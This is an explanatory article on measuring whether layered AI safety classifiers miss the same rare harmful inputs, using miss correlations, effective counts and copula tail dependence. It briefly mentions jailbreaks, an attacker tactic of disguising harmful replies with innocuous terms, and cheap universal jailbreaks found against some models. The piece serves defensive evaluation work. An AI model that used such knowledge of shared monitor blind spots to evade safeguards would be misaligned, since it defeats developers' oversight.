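# Whether independent safety classifiers miss the same rare harmful inputs, and how to measure it

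## Why developers combine safety classifiers, and what the combination assumes

A safety classifier checks whether an AI system's input or output is harmful. It may check a user's request, the model's reply, or an action that an AI agent (a model that can run code, send messages or use other tools) is about to take. Developers also train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but users find jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get around the refusal. A classifier gives the developer another chance to stop the harm.

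Safety classifiers sometimes overlook dangerous content, and users sometimes trick them, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a post about the cybersecurity safeguards on one of the company's Claude models. Anthropic's answer is to put several imperfect safeguards around the same model, an approach called defence in depth, which OpenAI also endorses. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) observe that developers rarely state the reasoning behind this approach, which is that one detector may catch what another misses. That reasoning holds to the extent that the detectors miss different inputs, because a second classifier that misses exactly the same inputs as the first adds expense but no protection.

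### Kinds of safety classifier

A guard model is a language model that a developer has fine-tuned (trained further on a narrow task) to tell harmful text from harmless. It reads the prompt, the reply or both, and returns a category or a number that rises with the estimated harm. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, fine-tuned a small Claude model into an "exchange classifier", which reads the prompt and then the reply, batch by batch, as the protected model writes it. They had it read both because attackers had learned to disguise the reply, for instance by having the model call chemical reagents "food flavorings". A classifier that reads only the reply sees little evidence of harm in such cases.

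Traditional guard models are trained on thousands of labelled examples, without the written policy behind the labels. A language-model judge is a general-purpose or specially built model that receives instructions, often the policy itself, along with the text to assess. It returns a verdict, sometimes after reasoning at length. Judges are flexible, but OpenAI reports that its own policy-reading judge, gpt-oss-safeguard, can be slow and costly, and that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform it. The distinction between judges and guard models is not always clear. Anthropic, for example, describes its classifiers as "prompted or specially fine-tuned Claude models".

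Probes read no text at all. As a language model processes a passage, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, the activations, and a probe is a small classifier trained on those numbers. The simplest kind multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and squashes the sum into a value between 0 and 1:

score = σ(w · a + b)

where a is the list of activations, w the weights, b a constant and σ the squashing function. The probe returns such a score at every token (a word or part of a word), so it can flag harm in the middle of a reply, as *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) points out. It is also very cheap, because the protected model has computed the activations already. Cunningham and colleagues put the cost of a probe on every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model at about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, against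 roughly 8 billion for a separate guard model of 4 billion parameters. The weakness is fragility. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), Google's researchers found that probes trained on short inputs failed to generalise to long ones.

Rule filters are the oldest and simplest kind of safety classifier. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested one that checks an agent's proposed actions against 174 regular expressions (search patterns for text). The filter uses no model and returns one of four verdicts: allow, warn, block, or review, which passes the case to a human. Anyone who knows the patterns can write an action that matches none of them.

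### Scores, thresholds and the two kinds of error

Guard models and probes usually return a score, with higher scores meaning more suspicious inputs. (If a classifier's raw output measures safety, the analyst first reverses its sign.) The developer chooses a threshold, and the classifier flags every input that scores at or above it. A miss is a harmful input that scores below the threshold, and a false alarm is a harmless input that the classifier flags. Misses therefore lie in the lower tail of the classifier's scores on harmful inputs.

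If a judge or rule filter returns only verdicts, developers can count its misses but have no scores that would show the tail of a distribution. Its verdicts can also be ambiguous. When a judge sends a harmful action to human review, whether that counts as a miss depends on what the reviewer decides. Yang scored the data with these cases as misses and again with them as catches, and the choice reversed five conclusions.

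Lowering a classifier's threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms. Anthropic did this deliberately with Fable 5, setting a "safety margin" so wide that the classifiers blocked many requests the company expected to be benign. Developers can also improve the trade-off by building a better classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that rewriting the rulebook and retraining the classifier cut the number of biology requests diverted to a weaker model by about 85%, while the classifier still generally caught harmful ones.

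A miss rate therefore means little without a false-alarm rate, so careful researchers fix the false-alarm rate before comparing miss rates. Cunningham and colleagues set each classifier to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Alotaibi and Ahmed set theirs to block 1% of 805 general instructions, or about eight prompts, but found that the same setting did not hold the rate at 1% on other harmless text. Miss rates vary between datasets too. Yang's rule filter missed 6.1% of the harmful actions in a collection that its developers had used to patch it, and 52.9% in a collection from a domain that the rules did not target.

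### The veto rule and the multiplication argument

The simplest way to combine classifiers is the veto rule, under which the system blocks an input if any classifier flags it. A harmful input then gets through only if every classifier misses it.

Suppose two classifiers, A and B, each miss 1% of harmful inputs. Out of 100,000 harmful inputs, A misses 1,000. If B misses the same share of those 1,000 as it does of harmful inputs in general, it misses 10 of them. The joint miss rate is then 1% × 1% = 0.01%, a hundredth of either classifier's own rate. This is the multiplication argument. In Yang's version, which uses real miss rates, a rule filter that misses 13.4% of harmful actions and a judge that misses 10.5% should together miss about 1.4% if their errors are independent.

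The joint miss rate always equals A's miss rate multiplied by the share of A's misses that B also misses. Using B's overall miss rate for that share assumes the two are equal, but the inputs that A misses are hardly a random sample of harmful inputs.

| Relation between the misses | Of A's 1,000 misses, B also misses | Joint miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| No overlap | 0 | 0% |
| Independence | 10 | 0.01% |
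| Partial overlap | 100 | 0.1% |
| Complete overlap | 1,000 | 1% |

The true joint miss rate can lie anywhere in this range. It falls below 0.01% when each classifier tends to catch what the other misses, as might happen if A missed mostly long inputs and B mostly short ones. It can never exceed the miss rate of the better classifier. In this example, compared with independence, such complementary misses can lower the joint rate by at most 0.01 percentage points, while overlapping misses can raise it by up to 0.99. Adding classifiers widens the gap between independence and complete overlap. If three classifiers each miss 1% of harmful inputs, all three miss the same input one time in a million under independence and one time in a hundred under complete overlap.

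A second member still helps when its misses partly overlap with the first's. In the third row, B stops 900 of the 1,000 inputs that A let through, even though the joint miss rate is ten times what multiplication predicts. Alotaibi and Ahmed show that a second member helps whenever it blocks anything the first admits, and that multiplying the miss rates gives the joint rate when the correlation between misses is zero. When misses overlap more than that, a developer who multiplies will overestimate how safe the system is.

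Combining classifiers can increase false alarms, because the combination blocks any input that at least one member blocks. If A and B each block 1% of harmless inputs, the pair blocks 1% when their false alarms coincide completely, 1.99% when they are independent and 2% when they never coincide. A developer who cannot accept the increase has to raise the thresholds, and each member then misses more harmful inputs.

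### How developers layer safeguards in production

Real systems mix the veto rule with other arrangements. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) lists the broad layers of protection for GPT-6 Astra, a model with advanced hacking abilities: refusals trained into the model, classifiers around it, and later detection of misuse. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), probes monitor the model's activations in higher-risk uses, and a suspicious pattern pauses the reply while a separate check decides whether the content is harmful. All conversations also go through fast classifiers that look only for sensitive topics in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. If any of these classifiers flags a conversation, a language-model judge called a "safety reasoner" decides whether to block the response.

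The topic classifiers work like a veto rule, because one flag is enough to escalate a conversation. Together with the judge, they form a cascade, in which harm gets through if either stage misses it. Overlapping misses therefore lower the overall miss rate in a cascade, whereas they raise it under a veto rule. If two stages would each miss 1% of harmful conversations, the cascade misses 1.99% when their misses are independent and only 1% when they overlap completely.

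Developers use cascades because they save computing. The production system that Cunningham and colleagues describe needs about a fortieth of the computing of their original exchange classifier. A probe screens every exchange and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a guard model, and the system refuses 0.05% of traffic overall. For the exchanges sent to the guard model, the system averages the two scores, with weights of 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the guard model, so neither score alone decides the outcome. But a harmful exchange that scores low on the probe never reaches the guard model.

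The multiplication argument applies more directly to a cascade combined with the safeguards outside it. An attacker gets a harmful answer from Astra only if the model complies and the monitors miss it. Anthropic likewise counts its classifiers as one layer alongside access controls, safety training and offline monitoring.

There is some outside evidence that layering helps. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research nonprofit FAR.AI ran the same attacks on four leading models to look for universal jailbreaks, which it defines as techniques that succeed on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. It found universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each. It found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimates that finding one for either model with its tools would cost more than $14,000. FAR.AI credits the strongest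 results to more than a year of investment in layered defences. But the test compared whole systems, so it cannot separate the benefit of combining classifiers that miss different inputs from the benefit of using classifiers that miss fewer inputs.

### Two meanings of "independent"

People call two classifiers independent when separate teams built them, or when they use different data or methods. In the statistical sense, classifiers A and B are independent if, among harmful inputs, learning that A missed one doesn't change the chance that B missed it. Multiplying their miss rates gives the rate at which both miss only if they are independent in this statistical sense.

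Developers pursue separate construction in the hope of getting statistical independence. OpenAI trains Astra's refusals on biological misuse separately from its classifiers "to decorrelate our safeguards". That is a sensible design choice, but whether it worked is a question about results, which a developer can answer only by running both safeguards on the same harmful inputs and counting. Separately built classifiers may still stumble over the same input because it is hard for any classifier. And a shared origin need not mean that two classifiers behave alike. Cunningham and colleagues trained a probe and two guard models on the same kind of data, and on jailbreak attempts the probe's scores agreed less with those of the larger guard model than the two guard models' scores agreed with each other. (They compared rankings across all the attempts, which is only indirect evidence about misses.)

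The restriction to harmful inputs matters because agreement across all traffic doesn't show how often both classifiers miss a harmful input. Any two competent classifiers agree on almost all traffic, since both pass the harmless majority and flag most of the rest. Developers should want this high overall agreement, but they need to measure shared misses separately.

### Three meanings of "rare"

Harmful inputs are rare in ordinary traffic. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives a sense of scale from the model's outputs, forecasting that about 8.6 in every 100,000 conversation turns would violate the company's harassment policy before the outer safeguards act. If one input in 10,000 is harmful, a million inputs contain 100 harmful ones, and a classifier with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% blocks about 1,000 harmless ones. Two classifiers with the miss rates used above would let through one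 harmful input per 100 million inputs if their misses were independent, and one per million if their misses overlapped completely. A random sample of traffic would rarely contain such misses, so testers assemble harmful inputs on purpose.

Misses can also be rare among harmful inputs. Cunningham and colleagues' best probe missed about 1.4% of the attacks in their test set. Joint misses may be even rarer. If two classifiers each miss 1% of 10,000 harmful inputs, and their misses are independent, the expected number of joint misses is one. A tester who found none, or three, would learn little about which row of the table applies.

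Finally, a score can be extreme, meaning far below the scores of most other harmful inputs, regardless of the threshold. The lowest-scoring 1% of harmful inputs are extreme for any classifier, but a classifier that misses half of all harmful inputs also misses inputs with ordinary scores. Misses and extreme scores coincide only when the threshold is low in the distribution of harmful scores, as it is for a good classifier. Two members' scores can agree closely on most harmful inputs and diverge on the lowest-scoring ones, or the reverse, so agreement on typical inputs doesn't reliably predict the joint misses of a strong ensemble.

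## Measuring joint misses from yes-or-no verdicts

To measure how often two members miss the same inputs, a tester runs both on the same set of harmful inputs and records which ones each misses. Each input then falls into one of four groups: missed by both members, only by the first, only by the second, or by neither. The table shows the number of inputs in each group for two members, A and B, that each miss 1% of 100,000 harmful inputs. The overlap is invented, but researchers have found correlations of about this strength between language-model judges.

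| | B misses | B catches | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A misses | 406 | 594 | 1,000 |
| A catches | 594 | 98,406 | 99,000 |
| Total | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

The joint miss rate is 406 in 100,000. If the misses were independent, both classifiers would miss only about 10 of the same inputs.

Both members must judge the same inputs. A tester who attacks A and B separately, with a different prompt for each, learns which harmful requests can get past both members when the wording is allowed to differ. Alotaibi and Ahmed treat this as a separate quantity, because the prompt that fools A may not fool B. They also note that the table doesn't describe a stack in which one member alters the prompt before the next one reads it.

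### The miss correlation

The usual summary of the table is the miss correlation, φ. To calculate it, give each member an indicator that equals 1 when the member misses an input and 0 when it catches it. The average of A's indicator over the harmful inputs is A's miss rate, p₁, and the average of B's is p₂. The product of the two indicators equals 1 only when both members miss, so its average is the joint miss rate. The covariance of the indicators is the average of their product minus the product of their averages:

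covariance = joint miss rate − p₁p₂

Because an indicator equals its own square, its variance is p(1 − p). Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives the correlation:

φ = (joint miss rate − p₁p₂) / √(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Rearranging gives the joint miss rate:

joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + φ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

This holds exactly for any two members. The term p₁p₂ is the joint rate under independence, and the rest is what correlation adds. Alotaibi and Ahmed apply the formula to stacked safeguards, and *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) applies it to pairs of models that judge the same claims.

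In the example, φ is 0.4. If the misses were independent, the joint miss rate would be 1% × 1% = 0.01%. The square root is 0.99%, so correlation adds 0.4 × 0.99% = 0.396%. The total is 0.406%, about 41 times the rate under independence.

The same correlation raises the joint miss rate by a much smaller factor when misses are common. If both members miss at rate p, the joint miss rate is 1 + φ(1 − p)/p times what it would be if their misses were independent. With φ at 0.4, that factor is 1.4 when each member misses half of all harmful inputs, 4.6 when each misses 10%, and about 400 when each misses 0.1%. For accurate classifiers, even a correlation that looks negligible matters. Two members that each miss 1% and have a φ of 0.09 miss the same input about ten times as often as they would if their misses were independent. If they shared no misses, φ would still be close to zero, at about −0.01.

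The joint miss rate depends on the members' own miss rates as well as on φ, so a lower φ does not guarantee a lower joint miss rate. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 open-weight language models judge whether fixed claims were true, and measured how often two models accepted the same false claim. They read the verdicts either from the models' text or from probes on their activations. Switching from text to probes cut the joint error rate from 13.3% to 9.1% because the probes made fewer errors, even though the correlation rose slightly, from 0.25 to 0.28.

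Gorbett and colleagues also compared pairs of models from the same family with pairs from different families. With one kind of probe, the correlation was 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them, but the joint error rate was nearly the same, at 9.8% and 8.9%. With another kind, the correlation was again lower across families, but the joint error rate was slightly higher. These results are weak evidence against the value of diversity among good safety classifiers, because the models in the study made errors often and correlation accounted for only about half of their joint errors. If two classifiers each missed 1% of harmful inputs, lowering φ from 0.36 to 0.26 would cut the joint miss rate by about 27%.

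### When the members have different miss rates

Two members can have a φ of 1 only if their miss rates are equal. Suppose A misses 1% of harmful inputs and B misses 10%. Even if B misses everything that A misses, B has many other misses that A doesn't share, and these hold the correlation down. If p₁ is the smaller miss rate, the largest possible value is

φ_max = √(p₁(1 − p₂) / (p₂(1 − p₁)))

The maximum possible φ for this pair, φ_max, is 0.30. At that value the overlap is complete, meaning B misses every harmful input that A misses. Adding B to A therefore catches nothing more, although adding A to B does. If two classifiers each miss 1% of harmful inputs, a φ of 0.30 means that B misses about 31% of the inputs A misses. Analysts sometimes divide φ by φ_max to put pairs on a common scale, where 1 always means complete overlap.

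The conditional miss rate is easier to interpret. It is the share of one member's misses that the other also misses, which in the example is 406 out of 1,000, or about 41%. It also determines how much a second member helps, because adding B to A lowers the miss rate by p₁ × (1 − the conditional miss rate). Here, B catches 594 of the 1,000 inputs that A misses.

The conditional miss rate, the share of classifier A's misses that classifier B also misses, can change if the two are swapped. It can also be high merely because B is weak. If B misses half of all harmful inputs, it will miss about half of the inputs A misses even if the two are independent. A tester therefore has to compare the conditional miss rate with B's overall miss rate.

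The odds ratio expresses that comparison as a single number. It divides the odds that B misses when A has missed by the odds that B misses when A has caught the input. From the table, this is (406 × 98,406) / (594 × 594), or about 113. A value of 1 means independence. The odds ratio has no upper limit even when the two miss rates differ, but it is easy to misread. Joint misses here are 41 times as common as independence predicts, not 113 times. Calculating the joint miss rate from the odds ratio also requires both members' miss rates.

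These measures can rank real pairs in opposite orders. Yang ran several language-model judges on 560 harmful agent actions. The table compares two pairs of those judges and counts an action sent to human review as caught.

| | GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku | Claude Opus and Claude Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Misses by each judge | 8 and 59 | 59 and 59 |
| Joint misses | 6 | 29 |
| φ | 0.25 | 0.43 |
| φ as a share of φ_max | 0.72 | 0.43 |
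| Odds ratio | 28 | 15 |

The two Claude models overlap more than GPT-5.5 and Haiku do by φ, but less by the odds ratio or φ/φ_max. The conditional miss rates explain the difference. Haiku missed six of the eight actions that GPT-5.5 missed (75%), while GPT-5.5 missed only six of the 59 that Haiku missed (10%). A developer who already uses Haiku would therefore catch 53 more actions by adding GPT-5.5, while one who already uses GPT-5.5 would catch only two more by adding Haiku.

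The odds ratio of 28 is also shaky. Had Haiku missed seven of GPT-5.5's eight misses instead of six, with the same total, the odds ratio would have been 67, and with all eight it would have been infinite. (Confidence intervals for such small counts come up later, with the estimation of tail dependence.)

### Two effective counts

Some researchers convert correlation into an effective number of ensemble members, which is easier to understand than φ. Two such counts are used for AI judges, and they can differ considerably for the same ensemble.

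The older one comes from survey sampling, where it is known as Kish's effective sample size. People in the same household tend to give similar answers, so interviewing five of them yields less information than interviewing five strangers. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, derive it for AI auditors. Suppose that k members all miss at rate p and that every pair has the same φ. For each input, take the share of members that miss it. Across inputs, the variance of that share is

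p(1 − p)/k × [1 + (k − 1)φ]

For n independent members, it would be p(1 − p)/n. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives the effective count. If the correlations differ between pairs, analysts use their average, φ̄:

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ̄)

For two members with a φ of 0.4, n_eff is 2/1.4, or 1.43. If the average correlation stays at 0.4, adding members raises n_eff toward a limit of 1/φ̄, or 2.5. Ghanem and Al-Bander point out that at a correlation of 0.5, no number of auditors is equivalent to more than two independent ones.

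Yang's count starts from the joint miss rate instead. It is the number of independent members, each missing at the ensemble's typical rate, that would produce the joint miss rate observed. The typical rate is the geometric mean of the members' miss rates (for two members, the square root of p₁p₂):

n_mult = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(geometric mean miss rate)

In the example, this is ln(0.00406) / ln(0.01), or about 1.20. Independent members would score 2. Members that overlap completely score 1 if their miss rates are equal and more if they differ, because their joint miss rate is the better member's rate, which is then below the geometric mean. This floor is 1.33 for members that miss 1% and 10%, so a count of 1.33 for that pair would mean that the weaker member contributes nothing. Yang therefore reports the floor beside every count. GPT-5.5 and Haiku, for example, scored 1.40 against a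 floor of 1.31. If no input gets past every member, the data give only a lower bound for the count.

Holding φ at 0.4 and varying the miss rate shows how the counts diverge.

| Miss rate of each member | Joint miss rate | Compared with independence | n_eff | n_mult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 35% | 1.4 times | 1.43 | 1.51 |
| 10% | 4.6% | 4.6 times | 1.43 | 1.34 |
| 1% | 0.41% | 41 times | 1.43 | 1.20 |
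| 0.1% | 0.04% | 401 times | 1.43 | 1.13 |

n_eff measures how much averaging over the members steadies the result. That matters for a panel that takes a majority vote or averages its scores. It stays the same however rare the misses are. n_mult measures how far the members' miss rates multiply, which is the relevant question under the veto rule. Treating n_eff as if it measured the same thing leads to errors: 1.43 independent members that each miss 1% would have a joint miss rate of about 0.14%, a third of the true figure.

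Neither count measures safety. Two independent members that each miss half of all harmful inputs score a perfect 2 on both counts, yet together they let through a quarter of those inputs. The correlated pair in the example scores worse but lets through only 0.41%.

### A study of nine language-model judges

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) gives the most detailed measurement of n_eff for a panel of judges. The panel had nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model judged 1,000 language-inference items, deciding whether the second of two sentences follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. Kohli counted an answer as an error if it differed from the one that 100 human annotators chose most often.

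Each of the nine models was wrong on 28% to 36% of items. The correlation between their errors averaged 0.391 and ranged from 0.16 to 0.60 across the 36 pairs, which gives an effective number of independent models (n_eff) of 2.18. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas multiplying their error rates, which assumes independent errors, predicts 0.04 such items.

Models from different companies were nearly as alike as models from the same company, and the three most correlated pairs were all between models from different companies. The majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Changing the wording of the prompt, the order of the labels or the randomness of the models' answers barely changed n_eff. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94.

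Even here, n_eff poorly predicts how often every judge fails. If the panel were 2.18 independent judges with the typical error rate, all of them would be wrong on about 86 items, not the actual 51. Applying Yang's formula to Kohli's figures gives an n_mult of about 2.6.

The study tested models on language inference, which differs from safety classification in ways that limit how far the results apply to safety classifiers. The models made errors about thirty times as often as a classifier that misses 1% of harmful inputs. Their errors also included every kind of wrong answer, whereas a miss is an error on a harmful input. However, Kohli repeated the calculation separately for each correct answer, which is closer to considering only harmful inputs, and found n_eff between 1.85 and 2.40.

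The labels are a more serious problem because they come from majority votes by human annotators. Of the 51 items that every model got wrong, 36 came from the third of items on which annotators disagreed most, and on 22 no answer had the support of half the annotators. Some of these shared errors may be reasonable readings of an ambiguous sentence, but ambiguity cannot explain the whole result. On the 179 items where at least 80% of annotators agreed, n_eff was still only 2.67. It was 1.99 on a separate task, choosing the better of two replies, for which Kohli used fixed answers instead of annotators' votes.

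Wrong labels would distort the results more in a safety test, where real joint misses are rare. Suppose 300 of 100,000 inputs labelled harmful are actually harmless. Two perfect classifiers would correctly let all 300 through, but the table would show a joint miss rate of 0.3% and a φ of 1. The inputs that every classifier misses are usually few enough for a person to recheck.

*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) later tested how far n_eff can be relied on, using 32 models and three language-inference tasks. Measured by errors against a single correct label, the panel was worth between 1.97 and 2.23 votes. The paper also estimated how many randomly drawn human answers would reproduce the full spread of human opinion as closely as the panel did, which gave between 2.3 and 3.75. Matching the variety of the models' deviations from human opinion instead gave between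 4.2 and 6.5. The judges and their answers were the same each time, so an effective count means little unless it is reported with the question it is meant to answer.

In *Blind to the Pivotal Vote*, Shu (2026) studied seven models that voted on whether pieces of code were correct, and replaced the vote of one randomly chosen model with the result of running some of the code's tests. The majority vote became 1.8 percentage points more accurate, but the change in n_eff was indistinguishable from zero. All of the gain came from the 16% of cases in which the models had split four to three, because a single vote cannot change any other outcome.

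Under the veto rule, a new member can change the outcome only on inputs that every existing member misses. These inputs are even rarer, and an average correlation over all harmful inputs gives little information about them.

### Why pairwise figures are not enough

The miss rates of two classifiers and the correlation φ between their misses determine how often both miss, but with three or more classifiers, the miss rates and pairwise correlations do not determine how often all of them miss.

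If three members each miss 100 of 10,000 harmful inputs and every pair shares exactly 10 misses, all three may miss anywhere from 0 to 10 of the same inputs. The number cannot exceed 10, because any input that all three miss is among the 10 that each pair shares. The table shows the two extremes.

| Harmful inputs missed by | No three-way overlap | Full three-way overlap |
|---|---|---|
| No member | 9,730 | 9,720 |
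| Exactly one member | 240 | 270 |
| Exactly two members | 30 | 0 |
| All three members | 0 | 10 |

Every pairwise figure is the same in both columns, with each φ at 0.09, each conditional miss rate at 10%, and n_eff at 2.54. But under the veto rule, the left-hand ensemble stops all 10,000 harmful inputs, while the right-hand one lets 10 through, a thousand times the 0.01 expected if the classifiers missed inputs independently. The left-hand column could arise if A and B both tended to miss very long inputs, B and C rare languages, and A and C computer code. The right-hand column could arise if a single style of jailbreak got past all three.

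*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves, with a three-model example, that how often each pair of models is wrong together does not determine how often all of them are. Each model is wrong on half the questions, and each pair is wrong together on a quarter, as independence would predict. All three may still be wrong together on a quarter of the questions or on none.

Chen's measurements suggest that the gap also matters in practice. On 330 mathematics problems, 67 language models from 21 providers all failed the same 17, or 5.2%. A statistical model fitted to the correlations between every pair predicted 2.3%. A simpler statistical model, based on the average correlation, was accurate for pairs but increasingly underestimated joint failures as the group grew. For all 67, the observed rate was about two and a half times its prediction. The size of the shortfall is uncertain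 because 17 problems is a small number, and the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from 3.0% to 8.1%. Solving mathematics problems also differs from spotting harm. Still, a developer who relied on pairwise correlations would have made the dangerous error of underestimating how often all the models fail together.

Pairwise figures don't determine how often three or more members all miss the same input, so reliability engineers often add an assumption. In the beta-factor model, which Ghanem and Al-Bander adapt to AI auditors, a common cause sometimes makes every member miss, and otherwise the members miss independently. The beta factor is the share of a member's misses that the common cause produces. Two members that each miss 1%, with a φ of 0.4, have a beta factor of about 0.40, so the common cause makes both miss about 0.40% of harmful inputs. Under this model, adding a third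 member of the same kind, or a tenth, would leave the joint miss rate at about 0.40%. The pairwise figures are also consistent with a much better outcome, in which the third member catches all 406 of the inputs that A and B both miss. The model assumes this doesn't happen, so a developer who uses it needs separate evidence that the misses have a common cause.

Alternatively, a tester can keep every member's verdict on every input, instead of only a table of correlations, and count how many inputs got past the whole ensemble and past any smaller combination of its members. This requires no assumption about how the misses arise, but it needs a large test set because the number of joint misses usually shrinks with each member added. When Yang combined a rule filter with four judges, only two of the 560 harmful actions got past all five.

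## Copulas and dependence among the lowest scores

A table of verdicts describes two members at one pair of thresholds, so it doesn't determine how often both will miss an input at other thresholds. Two pairs of classifiers have identical tables if, in each pair, each member misses 10% of harmful inputs and both miss the same 3.2%. But if a developer lowers the thresholds until each member misses only 1%, the first pair might jointly miss 0.13% and the second 0.24%. (The first pair follows a Gaussian copula and the second a Clayton copula; both are explained below.) A tester who had kept the scores could count the joint misses at the new thresholds.

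### From scores to a copula

Raw scores from different classifiers are hard to compare. A probe may give most harmful inputs a score above 0.9, while a guard model spreads its scores widely, so a gap of 0.1 means something different for each. Replacing each score with its rank among the harmful inputs puts the classifiers on a common scale. With n inputs, each classifier's lowest-scoring input gets 1/(n + 1), the next lowest 2/(n + 1), and the highest n/(n + 1). Aich, Hewage and Murshed (2025), in *Copula Based Fusion of Clinical and Genomic Machine Learning Risk Scores*, did this with scores from two models that predict death from breast cancer, one using clinical records and the other gene activity.

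After this step, each member's values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, whatever its original scores looked like. The only information left is how the two members' ranks are related, which the copula C describes. C(u₁, u₂) is the share of harmful inputs that fall in both the lowest fraction u₁ of A's scores and the lowest fraction u₂ of B's.

Sklar's theorem, which the mathematician Abe Sklar published in 1959, connects the copula to the original scores. Let F(x) be the share of harmful inputs that A scores at or below x, and G(y) the share that B scores at or below y. The theorem says that some copula C always satisfies

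share that A scores at or below x and B at or below y = C(F(x), G(y))

and that only one copula does so if the scores are continuous. When x and y are the members' thresholds, F(x) and G(y) are their miss rates, u₁ and u₂. Therefore

joint miss rate = C(u₁, u₂)

Moving a threshold changes u₁ or u₂ but does not change the copula C. If the members miss inputs independently, C(u₁, u₂) is u₁u₂. If their misses overlap as much as possible, C(u₁, u₂) is the smaller of u₁ and u₂.

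Malevergne and Sornette (2002), in *Tail Dependence of Factor Models*, point out that any strictly increasing transformation of two sets of scores also leaves their copula unchanged, but generally changes their ordinary correlation. A developer can therefore recalibrate a probe, or convert its output from a probability to log-odds, without remeasuring the dependence.

The scores need to be fine-grained. A judge that returns only verdicts gives C at a single point, and one that grades harm from 1 to 10 gives it at a handful of points. The ranks, like the verdicts, must come from harmful inputs only. Aich and colleagues ranked all their patients together, whether or not they later died, which suited their purpose but wouldn't suit a safety test.

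### χ, λ and η

The joint misses of good classifiers lie in the corner of the copula where both ranks are close to zero. The tail conditional miss rate describes that corner:

χ(u) = C(u, u) / u

χ(u) is the chance that B's score lies in its lowest fraction u, given that A's does. If both members miss at rate u, χ(u) equals the conditional miss rate from the previous section, and multiplying it by u gives their joint miss rate. χ(u) equals u under independence and 1 under complete overlap.

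The tail dependence coefficient, λ, is the limit of χ(u) as u goes to zero. If λ is 0.3, B will still miss about 30% of the inputs A misses however far the developer lowers the thresholds, so the joint miss rate falls only in proportion to the members' own miss rates. If λ is zero, B misses a shrinking share of A's misses, so a second member becomes more valuable as both members improve.

Statisticians call two variables with a λ of zero asymptotically independent, and the name misleads people. As Malevergne and Sornette warn, it doesn't imply that extreme events occur independently. The share of A's misses that B also misses may shrink very slowly, and a second coefficient, named after the statisticians Anthony Ledford and Jonathan Tawn, measures how slowly. Das and Fasen-Hartmann (2024), in *Asymptotic Independence in Higher Dimensions and Its Implications on Risk Management*, give the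 definition for high values. For low scores it becomes

C(u, u) ≈ u^(1/η) × ℓ(u)

where ℓ is a function that changes much more slowly than any power of u. Independence gives an η of 1/2, since the joint miss rate is then u². Positive tail dependence requires an η of 1, and values between 1/2 and 1 mean that joint misses vanish faster than single misses but more slowly than independence predicts. (Below 1/2, the members tend to catch what the other misses.)

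The coefficient η determines how much stricter thresholds reduce joint misses. If a developer cuts each member's miss rate tenfold, the joint miss rate falls by a factor of 10^(1/η), ignoring ℓ. That factor is 100 when η is 1/2, about 22 when η is 0.75, and 10 when η is 1.

### Four copula families

A tester can estimate C directly from the ranks wherever there are enough joint misses to count. When both scores are so low that there are too few, analysts usually assume a formula with one or two adjustable parameters. Four families of such formulas are enough to show how much the estimate depends on which one is chosen.

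**Gaussian.** Convert each member's ranks into values from a normal distribution and suppose that the two sets of values follow a bivariate normal distribution with correlation ρ. The copula is

C(u₁, u₂) = Φ_ρ(Φ⁻¹(u₁), Φ⁻¹(u₂))

where Φ⁻¹ turns a rank into a normal value and Φ_ρ is the bivariate normal distribution function. For any ρ below 1, λ is zero, and η is (1 + ρ)/2. A ρ of 0.5 therefore gives an η of 0.75.

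**Student t.** Start with the same pair of normal values, then divide both by the same random number, whose spread depends on a parameter ν, the degrees of freedom. For a few inputs the divisor is close to zero, and both values land far from the centre. Venter, Barnett and colleagues (2021), in *Multivariate Copulas for Financial Modeling*, describe this as a common shock that hits all the variables with the same factor. The shock makes joint extremes more likely, but it also produces more cases in which one value is very high and the other very low, so the overall correlation stays as it was. Frahm, Junker and Schmidt (2005), in *Estimating the tail-dependence coefficient*, give the resulting coefficient, which in the notation used here is

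λ = 2t_{ν+1}(−√((ν + 1)(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ)))

where t_{ν+1} is the distribution function of Student's t with ν + 1 degrees of freedom. With ν at 4 and ρ at 0.5, λ is about 0.25. Raising ν to 10 lowers it to about 0.08, and as ν grows without limit the copula turns into the Gaussian. Even when ρ is zero, λ is about 0.08 for a ν of 4. Two members with uncorrelated scores can thus share a noticeable fraction of their most extreme misses.

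**Clayton.** This family concentrates dependence among the lowest ranks:

C(u₁, u₂) = (u₁^(−θ) + u₂^(−θ) − 1)^(−1/θ)

with λ = 2^(−1/θ). It would suit two members that agree closely about which harmful inputs look most innocent and less closely about which look most dangerous. The family also turns up as an approximation to others. Demarta and McNeil, in *The t Copula and Related Copulas*, keep only the observations from a t distribution that lie below a joint threshold, lower that threshold step by step, and find that a Clayton copula approximates the dependence that remains. Frahm and colleagues report that a broad class of other copulas approaches the Clayton exactly when treated in this way.

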